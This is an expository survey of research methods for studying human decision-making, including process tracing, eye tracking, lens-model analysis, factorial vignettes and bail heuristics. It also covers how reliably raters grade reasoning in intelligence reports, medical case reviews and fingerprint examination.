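With 12 moves within a family and 4 within an attribute, the index is (12 − 4) ÷ (12 + 4) = 0.5. It ranges from −1, for someone who only compares families one fact at a time, to 1, for someone who only reads family by family. Researchers tend to take a high value as a sign that the person is forming an overall view of each option, in which a good point can make up for a bad one, and a low value as a sign that she is ruling options out on single features.

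*Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy* (1994) examined how the index behaves when people open boxes at random, and found that it can mislead. On the social worker's screen, each box has eight others about the same family but only two with the same fact about another family. If she clicked at random, about 80% of the moves that count would be within a family, and her index would average (8 − 2) ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.6. Her 0.5 is slightly less than chance would produce, although it looked like a clear preference for reading family by family. On a grid with equal numbers of options and attributes, random clicking would average zero.

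The remedy is an index that compares the observed moves with those expected from random search on a grid of the same size. By 2011, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues preferred this version. Readers of older studies that used Payne's index should check the shape of the grid before accepting the conclusions.

### Distortion risk

In ordinary work, people seldom uncover facts one box at a time. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, use the term "distortion risk" for the danger that a method changes the process it is meant to record. This risk has at least three components. People may behave differently because they know a camera or microphone is on. The layout of the information may change their strategy. The setting may also be far from normal life, as when someone makes a choice while lying inside a brain scanner.

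They place a scanner at the risky end of the scale and an eye tracker mounted under a screen much nearer the safe end. These ratings seem sensible but are mostly informed guesses. As they acknowledge, nobody has systematically measured the distortion that most of these methods cause. Thinking aloud is one of the exceptions, with a long record of experiments comparing people who talk through a task with people who work silently.

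Opening a box in Mouselab takes more effort than glancing at a number, and Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) warn in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* that this can alter how people process the information. There is some evidence that people tend to search more systematically with Mouselab than with an eye tracker, and that their choices can differ too. A researcher using Mouselab to study how nurses check a chart could therefore overestimate how methodical they are.

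An artificial setting can change how people behave even when the recording is unobtrusive. Brunyé and colleagues describe a study by Evans and colleagues in which clinicians looked for disease in medical images. In a typical laboratory test, half the cases show disease. Clinicians missed substantially more of the same cases when the researchers slipped them into the normal workflow, where fewer than 1% of cases show disease. An eye tracker in the laboratory would have recorded how clinicians search when they expect to find disease.

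### What doctors look at when a colleague is wrong

In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to study how doctors deal with a mistaken suggestion. They gave 12 written cases to each of 19 doctors training in Rotterdam, 16 in internal medicine and three in emergency medicine. Every case came with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague. Each doctor saw six right diagnoses and six wrong ones, and the cases with right diagnoses for half the group had wrong ones for the other half.

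In one case, a 32-year-old woman has pain that began around her navel and moved to the lower right of her abdomen, which sounds like appendicitis. She is also having IVF treatment, and the correct diagnosis is a twisted ovary. Before the experiment, two experienced doctors had marked the passages in each case that supported only the correct diagnosis or only the wrong one. The residents read with their chins on a rest while the tracker recorded one eye 500 times a second. They had no time limit and said their diagnosis aloud after reading.

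The residents got 57% of the cases right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was incorrect. In the gout case, none of those who read that a colleague suspected a skin infection reached the right answer.

Staal and colleagues had expected residents to look longest at the evidence for whichever diagnosis they eventually gave. Their recordings show a different pattern:

| Colleague's suggestion | Resident's diagnosis | Number of readings | Seconds on evidence for the right diagnosis | Seconds on evidence for the wrong diagnosis | Total seconds on the case |
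|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 69 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 68 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 86 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 71 |

Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion looked at the evidence for the right diagnosis 25 times on average, compared with 16 or 17 times in the other groups, and spent over 50% more time on it. Time spent on evidence for the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between groups. Neither did confidence, which averaged between 64% and 67% in every group, so asking residents how sure they were would not have helped to find the mistakes.

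The important row of the table contains only 22 readings, and their times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.1 seconds. It is also unclear whether these residents found the right answer because they spent longer on the relevant facts, or whether they spent longer on the IVF treatment because they already knew enough about twisted ovaries to realise that it mattered. Staal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because experts reading scans also spend more of their time on the areas that matter. If this explanation is right, telling residents to read more carefully would help less than teaching them more medicine.

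### Why looking is not the same as using

The last row of the table shows that residents who accepted a wrong suggestion looked at the evidence against it for 3.9 seconds, almost exactly as long as residents who accepted a correct one. They saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, or none.

In an early study by Kundel and Nodine, which Brunyé and colleagues describe, radiologists searched chest X-rays for small growths in the lung. The researchers classified each miss by where and for how long the radiologist had looked. In about 30% of misses, the eyes never came close to the growth. In about 25%, they rested near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist had not recognised it as an object. In the remaining 45%, they rested there for longer. Nobody can observe whether a radiologist failed to recognise a growth or recognised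 it and dismissed it, so the split between the last two groups depends on the researchers' cut-off. But wherever the cut-off goes, the eyes rested near the growth in about 70% of misses.

A long look is ambiguous. People look longer at things that are important, but also at things that are hard to read or understand, or that are in a prominent place. Kim and colleagues had 24 people choose between gambles and, in other rounds, name the price at which they would sell one. Half saw the amount of money above the probability of winning it, and half saw the reverse. The top number drew 77% of first looks, and people spent 1.7 seconds on it compared with 1.3 on the bottom number. The layout had no significant effect on what they chose or what price they named. With about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but a reviewer who took looking time as a measure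 of importance would have been badly misled.

The same experiment also gives a reason to keep using eye tracking. People tended to choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize, but asked a higher price for one with a poor chance of a large prize. They looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when setting a price. Across many trials, with the layout balanced, people's attention shifted along with what they seemed to value.

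An assessor can also make the opposite error, because experts may take in things without looking straight at them. According to Brunyé and colleagues, experienced radiologists can often tell from a first overall impression that a mammogram contains cancer, before they start searching it. An assessor who required a fixation on every relevant spot would penalise them for this skill.

### Judgement analysis

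Someone who wants to know what a person uses, as opposed to what she looks at, can ignore the search altogether and examine how her answers change from case to case. A social worker might read 100 short reports and rate the danger to each child from 0 to 100. The researcher turns the facts in each report into numbers, then uses regression, a statistical technique that finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings. The result might be:

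predicted rating = 10 + 12 × severity of injury (0 to 4) + 5 × number of earlier reports

For a child with an injury of severity 2 and three earlier reports, the formula gives 10 + 24 + 15 = 49. If she gave that child 55, the formula is 6 points too low. She may have noticed something that the researcher did not code, applied a rule that a weighted sum cannot express, or been a little harsher that afternoon.

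Severity's larger number in the formula does not make it the more important cue, because a step on a five-point scale is not comparable with one more report in a file. Researchers therefore often multiply each number by the cue's standard deviation, a measure of how much the cue typically varies across the cases. If severity typically varies by 1 and the number of earlier reports by 2, the two cues typically move her rating by 12 and 10 points. If she had instead read a batch in which the injuries were nearly all alike, with a standard deviation of 0.25, severity would typically move her rating by 3 points and earlier reports still by 10. She would be applying the same formula, but from the analysis she would appear to care mainly about earlier reports.

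The choice of cases therefore matters a great deal, and the safest cases resemble her normal work. But in real files, badly injured children may also tend to have more earlier reports, and when two cues are correlated, regression cannot reliably separate their effects on her judgment. Researchers can solve this by inventing cases in which the cues are unrelated, but some of the invented families will be unlike any she has met.

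### The lens model

These weights show which cues influenced the social worker, but not whether they should have. The lens model, which Kenneth Hammond adapted from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, covers both questions. It treats the cues as a lens between a person's judgement and the truth she is trying to judge, which she cannot see directly. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of predicting students' college grades from their school grades and test scores. A researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the predictions and another to the grades the students went on to get, then compares the two.

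The lens model equation splits accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Each symbol is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The table gives invented values for two college admissions officers who judge the same students.

| Symbol | What it measures | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the real grades | 0.80 | 0.80 |
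| Rₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the officer's predictions | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| G | How closely those two weighted sums agree | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | How closely the parts that the two sums leave unexplained agree | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| rₐ | How accurate the officer's predictions are | 0.55 | 0.53 |

For officer A, the first part of the equation is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.504, and the second is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.043. The total is 0.55.

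The officers are about equally accurate, so an outcome measure would barely separate them. But officer A has a good idea of which cues matter and applies it inconsistently, while officer B consistently applies the wrong weights. Officer B needs to learn what predicts college grades, whereas officer A might do better with a formula. If a computer applied A's own weights consistently to every student, its predictions would correlate with the real grades at G × Rₑ = 0.72, compared with 0.55 for A's own predictions. Doing the same for B would raise the correlation only from 0.53 to 0.56.

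A consistent person can still have a low Rₛ. An officer who always gives top marks to anyone with either excellent grades or an excellent test score is following a clear rule, but no weighted sum will fit it well. Researchers can check for this by including a few cases twice. If the officer gives the same answers both times, the low Rₛ is due to the formula's poor fit rather than the officer's inconsistency.

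The full equation also requires knowing the truth, which brings back some of the problems that lead people to use process measures. In child protection, nobody knows what would have happened if a child had been left at home, so usually only the person's side of the lens is available. Where the truth is known, the equation has been used often. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results for 259 tasks from 78 papers and described people's accuracy as fairly high on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 29 studies and 1,032 people, reports an average accuracy of 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. We can learn little about the people from these figures without also knowing how predictable their tasks were. An accuracy of 0.42 would be excellent in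 a task where the best formula reaches only 0.45, but poor in officer A's job.

### Factorial surveys

Few professionals will read a hundred invented cases for a researcher, so a factorial survey spreads the cases over many people. The researcher writes a template for a vignette, and a computer fills in the details at random. For example, the child might be two, six or twelve, and the mother might welcome the visit, put up with it or refuse to open the door. Six features with three versions each give 3⁶ = 729 possible cases, of which each participant might see ten.

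Random assignment makes the results easier to interpret than those from real files. The children whose mothers refuse to open the door are, on average, as old and as badly hurt as the others, so if participants rate them as in more danger, the refusal caused the difference, apart from any due to chance. The method also suits features that people might not admit to using. No participant sees two versions of a case that differ only in the family's ethnicity, so participants find it harder to guess what the researcher is testing.

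With only ten cases from each participant, however, the weights describe the group rather than any one member. If half the participants become more worried when a mother is very young and half become less worried, the average weight on her age could be zero. The random details can also produce absurd families unless the researcher rules out some combinations.

*Child Protection Decision Making* (Stokes and Schmidt, 2012) reports a factorial study of child welfare workers in British Columbia. The workers' risk ratings and decisions about services varied with the facts of the case, but also with their degree, experience and satisfaction with supervision. A study like this gives much weaker evidence about the effect of a worker's degree than about the effect of the case facts, because researchers can randomly assign a fictional child's injuries but not a real worker's education.

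### Bail decisions in English courts

When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions, or hold them in custody. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) analysed the decisions of individual magistrates on invented cases and of benches of magistrates on real ones. It compared weighted sums with a much simpler rule called the matching heuristic. This rule goes through a short list of questions in order and gives a stricter decision as soon as one answer points towards it. If no answer does, the defendant gets unconditional bail. Dhami found that a single cue usually determined the magistrates' decision.

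*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) reports Dhami's finding that, in two courts, the simple rule predicted bail decisions better than a more complex model based on due process, in which magistrates would weigh all the relevant facts. The simple rule relied on decisions already made by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Dhami calls this "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the facts of the case. Following them might have been defensible if they had reflected those facts.

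In the real hearings, a magistrate and a prosecutor may have agreed because both responded to something in the courtroom that the researcher did not code, such as how the defendant behaved. This is less of a concern in the invented cases, where the magistrates had only the written facts and their decisions still matched the simple rule more closely than the weighted sums.

### Stated weights and inferred weights

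Researchers can also ask people how much weight they give each cue, for instance by having them divide 100 points among the cues. These stated weights often differ from the weights inferred from their decisions. Some of Dhami's magistrates relied on facts about the defendant that the law on bail does not mention, but did not report those facts as influential. They may have been unaware of this, though they also had an obvious reason not to admit it.

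*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) compares what doctors say influences them, what they look up and what affects their decisions. It recorded which information 30 British family doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The pattern resembled the doctors' own ratings of how much each item influenced them, but not the weights that judgement analysis inferred from their decisions. The paper suggests that doctors know what they attend to rather than what affects their decisions. If so, an assessor might find that a doctor's account matches a record of what she looked at, even though neither reveals what drove her decision.

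A common reply is that people know more about their own policies than they can put into numbers. Dividing 100 points among eight cues is an odd task, and few people have practised it. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) tested recognition instead. They asked people to find their own policy among descriptions of several people's policies, and many could, even when the weights they had stated matched it poorly. In a similar test in the prescribing research, 32 family doctors were no better at picking out the policies they had stated than the ones inferred from their decisions. This is at least consistent with the reply, since doctors who had no idea how they really prescribed should have found the policies they had stated easier to recognise. But it doesn't show that the doctors were good at recognising either.

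Newer evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), people repeatedly chose between options with nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. In three studies with more than 230 people each, the average correlation between the weights people reported and those inferred from their choices was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57. About half the people in the first two studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who did so lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

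The experiment also compared people's accounts with outsiders' guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson had done. The outsiders saw all of someone's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. Even so, the choosers' own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the inferred weights as the outsiders' guesses did. This was a much more demanding test of self-reports than Nisbett and Wilson's, because their outsiders had not seen the decisions.

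One reason for the better results may be that the researchers allowed for shortcuts. If someone decides on one attribute and an analyst fits a weighted sum of nine, some of the mismatch between her account and the weights will come from the analyst's model. But people were worse at describing the shortcuts themselves. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported the whole method that best fitted their choices, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied greatly from person to person, and neither reasoning ability nor how introspective people considered themselves predicted it, so an assessor could not have known in advance whose account to trust. Unlike magistrates, these participants also had no professional reputation to protect.

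### The right predictions for the wrong reasons

Even a model that predicts every decision can be wrong about how the person made it. Two magistrates might, for example, use the same three questions to decide on bail: whether the prosecution opposes it, whether the previous bench refused it, and whether the police held the defendant. One asks the questions in order and refuses bail at the first yes. The other answers all three, counts the yeses, and refuses bail if there is at least one. The two would agree on all eight possible combinations of answers, so no number of decisions could show which of them had considered all three questions.

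The same problem arises with real data. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) tried to repeat Dhami's result with 639 files from two traffic judges in Israel. They compared the matching heuristic and the weighted sum on equal terms, partly in response to a criticism that Dhami had let only the heuristic choose how many cues it used. They then tested each model on cases that had not been used to fit it. The heuristic no longer came out ahead. The best versions of the two models predicted about equally well, although the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted sum used between six and nine.

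Neither model predicted the sentences well. The simple rule was right about whether a punishment would be harsh or lenient in roughly 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This may be partly because the researchers could not work out how the judges combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms, so they gave the three equal weight. When models fit this loosely, a tie between them is weak evidence about how either judge thought. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss the matter.

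Researchers call a model of choice "as-if" when it only has to predict decisions, whether or not people actually follow its steps. A process model also has to get the steps right, and records of search are most useful for testing this. The priority heuristic, a proposed rule for choosing between gambles, has people compare the worst possible results first, so people who use it should look at the worst results more often, and for longer, than at the best ones. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen tested this in 2008 with an online version of Mouselab and found that what people looked at was largely inconsistent with the rule. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues cite work by Glöckner and Herbold in which prospect theory, probably the best-known account of how people choose under risk, predicted choices well but its assumptions about the process failed.

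Researchers could probably use Mouselab to tell the two magistrates apart as well. One would open a single box whenever the prosecution opposed bail, and the other would open all three. But if the first magistrate had already made up her mind and opened the other boxes out of duty, their records would look the same.

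## How reliably can experts grade other people's reasoning?

Someone has to read a magistrate's reasons for refusing bail to judge whether they were good, because a record of which boxes she opened cannot show this. In a reasoning audit, trained raters do the same for an organisation, scoring a sample of its reports, notes or case files against a rubric. US intelligence agencies have to grade their analysts' reports this way, and researchers have tested how far to trust the grades.

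### Running an audit

An auditor checking how well a defence ministry's analysts reason first has to choose which reports to read. Managers who nominate reports will tend to pick good ones, and an audit that follows a scandal will look mostly at bad ones, so a random sample is safer. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* (2017) sets out a plan for sampling hospital files to compare the care of emergency patients admitted at weekends with that of patients admitted on weekdays. The researchers would draw 200 files from each of 20 hospital trusts and share them among 80 reviewers. Of the 4,000 files, 800 would get a second reviewer, which is enough to measure agreement between reviewers without reading every file twice.

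The auditor then writes or adopts a rubric. Suppose an analyst argues that tanks near a border are preparing to invade. A rater scoring how well she considers alternatives might give her 0 if she mentions no other explanation, 1 if she mentions that the tanks could be on exercise, and 2 if she weighs the evidence for an exercise. She would get 3 if she also named something to watch for, such as the arrival of field hospitals, that would help distinguish an invasion from an exercise. A rater can point to the sentence that earns each mark. Raters given only the labels "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" would have to set the boundaries themselves.

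Even a detailed rubric leaves room for interpretation, so raters practise together first. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019; not the child protection paper with almost the same title) describes a two-hour session for 15 raters in Melbourne. The raters studied the rubric, marked a sample report alone, agreed on marks in groups of three, and then argued over the differences between groups until everyone accepted one interpretation. They repeated this with two more reports and marked a final one alone so the organiser could check whether they were ready.

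After practising, raters should grade alone. The auditor calculates inter-rater reliability from these first grades, because discussion hides how far apart the raters were. Where the grades differ, the auditor can average them, ask the raters to talk until they agree, or bring in another person. Discussion may reveal that a rater overlooked a paragraph, but it also lets the more senior or more stubborn rater impose their grade.

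The last step is to tell people the results. An analyst who sees her grades knows what to work on, but she may treat one rater's harsh opinion as a fact about her ability.

### Why Directive 203 was written

Two failures led to the American system. The intelligence agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a formal estimate for the government. Several inquiries put much of the blame on the agencies. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required standards for analysis and regular reviews of finished reports. The law also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI issued the standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

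ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, lists with the one-word names that people in the agencies use:

| Standard | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods |
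| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely the main judgements are, and explain the doubts |
| 3. Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgements |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| 5. Relevance | Address what matters to the reader, and what follows from it |
| 6. Logic | Give a clear main message, support it with evidence and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge contrary information |
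| 7. Consistency | Explain whether and why judgements have changed since earlier reports |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows, without avoiding difficult ones |
| 9. Visual | Use maps, charts or pictures where they help |

Some of this is easy to check. For instance, the second standard requires "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" 80% to 95%. Whether reasoning is "coherent" is much more a matter of opinion.

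Critics have argued that the directive treats the wrong problem. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in 1978 that the leaders who read the reports, not the analysts, usually made the worst mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures. Others complain that good analysts already did most of what the directive requires. Both points may be right, but neither shows whether raters can tell a well-reasoned report from a badly reasoned one.

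### How the agencies grade reports

In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) draws on a career in US intelligence to describe the grading. Each year an ODNI group called Analytic Integrity and Standards takes a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, then meet and agree on a score. A third grader reviews the result, and the group summarises its findings for Congress.

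The group normally leaves out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to establish. Its grades therefore measure almost entirely the reasoning process, and graders can give top marks to a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has run a similar system since about 2008. Every six months its board picks reports at random and gives each to two analysts from a different division, who may know little about the subject. That makes them less likely to protect a colleague, but also less likely to notice that the writer has left out an obvious explanation. They justify each score with a written comment. The agency publishes the scores internally as totals for the whole organisation and uses them to plan training, but doesn't tell analysts how their own reports scored.

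ODNI also circulates exemplary reports and has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards, according to Bishop. For a study of how much editing improves reports, editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, devised a way to label each correction to a draft with the standard it served. After the study, they saw that the labels might also be useful as feedback. An analyst could then tell that an editor had added a sentence to meet the "alternatives" standard and not as a matter of taste. The editors thought this might lead analysts to follow the standards more closely, but Bishop reports no test of the idea.

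These programmes depend on someone keeping them going. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Department of Defense in 2011, the existing evaluations were not serious and produced little usable data. He revived them, but they lapsed again soon after he left.

### How far raters agree

The Melbourne raters were humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays. Over four days they used a slightly simplified version of ODNI's rubric to grade 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. Each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. The raters skipped the standard on consistency, since an invented problem has no earlier reports to be consistent with, and their marks on the other eight were added together. (*Better Together* gives the maximum total as 31, but the marks it describes add up to only 23.)

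The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.366, which is poor by a common rule of thumb (below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent). Averages of several raters' grades were much more reliable, and the improvement was close to what a standard formula predicts.

The Spearman–Brown formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k raters when the reliability of one rater is r:

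reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging several raters' grades makes them more reliable. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.40, meaning that 40% of the variation in the grades comes from differences between the reports and 60% from the rater's own quirks and slips. If three raters' quirks and slips are unrelated, averaging their grades cuts that 0.60 to 0.20, and reliability rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67. Five raters would reach 0.77, but each added rater helps less, and reaching 0.90 would take 14.

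Starting from the Melbourne figure of 0.366, the formula gives:

| Raters averaged | Reliability found | Reliability predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.90 |

*Better Together* sensibly recommends at least three raters per report, but 0.608 is an average over every possible group of three, with a 95% interval from 0.416 to 0.800. An agency whose three raters happened to fall near the bottom of that interval could do little better than a single rater with a good rubric.

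Improving the rubric can be cheaper than hiring more raters. When the researchers dropped the rubric's standard on visual information, which hardly suited these written puzzles, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as high as that of six raters using the full rubric.

The number of raters an auditor needs also depends on how the grades will be used. If a ministry only wants to compare this year's average with last year's, errors in individual grades will largely cancel out over a large sample, provided the raters are equally strict in both years. But if an analyst's promotion depends on one report, an error in that grade will not cancel out. Asking the Melbourne raters how sure they were would not have alerted her to the error, since most were fairly or somewhat confident in their grades.

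It is hard to know whether ODNI's graders do better. They have more training and experience than the Melbourne raters, and they discuss their grades, whereas the Melbourne figures come from simple averages. But real reports are longer and messier than answers to a self-contained puzzle. Nobody outside the agencies seems to have published a test of the official procedure on real reports.

### Do the grades match expert judgement?

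High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are measuring the quality of reasoning, since they could all be rewarding neat headings. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) therefore separates three assumptions behind the directive: different people can apply the standards consistently, reports that score well are well reasoned, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. It tests the first two and leaves the third for later research.

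The researchers ran two experiments with postgraduates in London, who used the rubric to grade reports on similar invented problems. In the first, the raters had about half an hour to study the rubric and ask about its terms. In the second, new raters also spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in groups of two or three and agreeing on its marks. The researchers compared the grades with 0-to-100 ratings of the same reports by members of their own project, who knew the problems and solutions well.

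| | No group practice | Group practice |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Reliability with three raters per report | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.293 | 0.614 |
| Average gap between two raters' totals | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |

Marcoci and colleagues conclude that even brief practice substantially improves both agreement among raters and the match with experts. The design makes the evidence for better agreement less convincing. For the second experiment, they chose the 13 reports on which raters had agreed least in the first, and some of that disagreement was probably due to chance and would have shrunk without practice. People who had practised together also graded the same report. If one group had talked itself into being strict, its report would have received uniformly low marks, which would have registered as agreement about a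 bad report. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the 0.612 runs from slightly below zero to 0.894.

Neither problem easily explains why the grades moved closer to the experts', so practice probably helped. But the experts knew the right answers and may have given higher scores to reports that reached them. If so, the correlation of 0.614 partly reflects who solved the puzzle rather than who reasoned well.

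Practice brought raters closer together on the standards for uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual material. They still disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources and whether its argument was clear and logical, which is close to the main thing the audit is supposed to measure.

### Objections to the rating scale

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who worked with the Melbourne team, has been one of the scale's most detailed critics. Riehle cites his warning that a tired or bored rater may look for surface signs that an analyst has met a standard instead of judging how well she has met it. Such a rater could easily spot a heading marked "Assumptions" but miss an assumption the analyst didn't notice she was making.

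The Melbourne raters described this happening. One felt that the rubric rewarded people merely for adding headings, and another had seen a report score very well although it did not answer the question. An analyst who gave a probability without explaining it could earn a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and got it wrong lost marks. Something similar can happen in real reviews. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025), reviewers of a high-profile assessment of Russian interference were short of time, which probably led them to focus on precise wording and sourcing rather than larger changes to the argument.

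Van Gelder also objects to how the standards are divided. The first combines sources and methods in one mark, although an analyst may describe her sources carefully and never mention her method. The standards on alternatives and logic overlap, because arguing that an explanation best fits the evidence involves comparing it with other explanations.

Adding up the marks creates another problem, because a simple total counts a good chart as much as a sound argument. An analyst could make a serious error of logic and recover the marks elsewhere. ODNI's rubric does not tell raters to add up the marks, but managers like a single number. Van Gelder discusses giving the standards different weights or setting a minimum mark for logic. The London researchers tried a form of weighting that counted evidence and reasoning more than communication. The weighted grades matched the experts slightly less well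 than the plain totals, at 0.512 against 0.614 after practice. This does not rule out better weights, especially since the weighted system lost some detail by sorting reports into only five categories.

Van Gelder's last complaint is that rating takes too much effort. To check whether an analyst has considered every plausible alternative, a conscientious rater has to think of the alternatives herself, which can be nearly as much work as writing the report. The 26 pages of guidance are too few to teach a beginner logic and more than an expert needs. Van Gelder suggests that it may be quicker to start from full marks and deduct for flaws. The rater could then stop at the first fatal flaw, though the analyst may learn less about how to improve.

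The scale still has considerable strengths. It reflects decades of experience, gives thousands of analysts the same vocabulary, and already requires three people to look at each report. Bishop notes that many critics accept it as better than what came before, at least for improving the weakest work. An analyst can also dispute a grade of 0 for alternatives by pointing to a paragraph in her report, which she could not do if a supervisor just felt that the report was thin.

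### Hindsight in case reviews

Raters who agree with each other and have an excellent rubric can still be unfair because they know how the case ended. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

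The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers were significantly harsher on the version with the worse injury.

Knowing the result can also change what reviewers find in the file. Van Sassen and colleagues describe a study led by Laura Zwaan in which doctors reviewed identical diagnostic work on ambiguous cases and found twice as many errors when the diagnosis had turned out to be wrong. A longer file may make this worse. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024) suggests that reviewers who know of a bad outcome may look for signs of it, such as slight changes on a heart tracing that nobody could have interpreted with confidence at the time.

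Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that their judgments are sound. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more often than chance on whether the care had been appropriate, and their experience made no apparent difference. But if they could all see which patients had suffered most, that alone could have led them to judge the care inappropriate in the same cases.

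According to research cited by van Sassen and colleagues, warning reviewers about the bias does not work. Pausing to think did not help in their own study either. Supervisors scored each trainee again after writing feedback, and the gap in scores between good and bad outcomes stayed the same.

The better remedy is to hide the outcome. Someone who will not be grading removes everything written after the decision, including the letter of complaint, and mixes in files from cases that ended well, because reviewers who receive only complaints can guess the outcome. This is practical for a planned audit but not for a supervisor who was there when the patient collapsed. Van Sassen and colleagues also think hiding the outcome would lose useful feedback. Supervisors who knew of a bad outcome made more criticisms, and 88% of criticisms were specific, compared with 44% of praise. They recommend separating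 the score from the written feedback. An auditor could go further and collect the scores before revealing the outcome and asking for comments.

Hiding the outcome is harder in intelligence analysis, because graders already know whether a war broke out. The simplest precaution is to grade reports soon after publication, while the outcomes of most of their forecasts are still unknown.

Reviews that cover many years of past work also raise doubts about who is grading and why. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports because they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds written over the previous decade. Stabile argues in *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* that one of them, on women in white supremacist violence, was strong analysis and that the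 administration withdrew it for political reasons. Several raters with no stake in the result could grade the retracted reports mixed with others from the same years, without knowing which were which. This would be more informative than quoting the directive, which will not resolve such a dispute.

### Marking the evidence during the task

In "white box" studies, fingerprint examiners mark the features they rely on as they work, which gives researchers a record of the grounds for their conclusions. "Black box" studies test only how accurate and consistent examiners' conclusions are. *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (2014) used the white box approach to find out how much detail examiners need before they conclude that two prints came from the same finger.

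*Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which 170 volunteer examiners each compared 22 pairs of prints, drawn at random from a pool of 320. One print in each pair was a latent, such as a burglar might leave on a window, and the other was a clear print from a known person. The examiners marked the minutiae, which are points where a ridge ends or splits, and showed which ones corresponded. About 12 examiners marked each latent, so the researchers could see how much examiners differ in what they notice in the same print.

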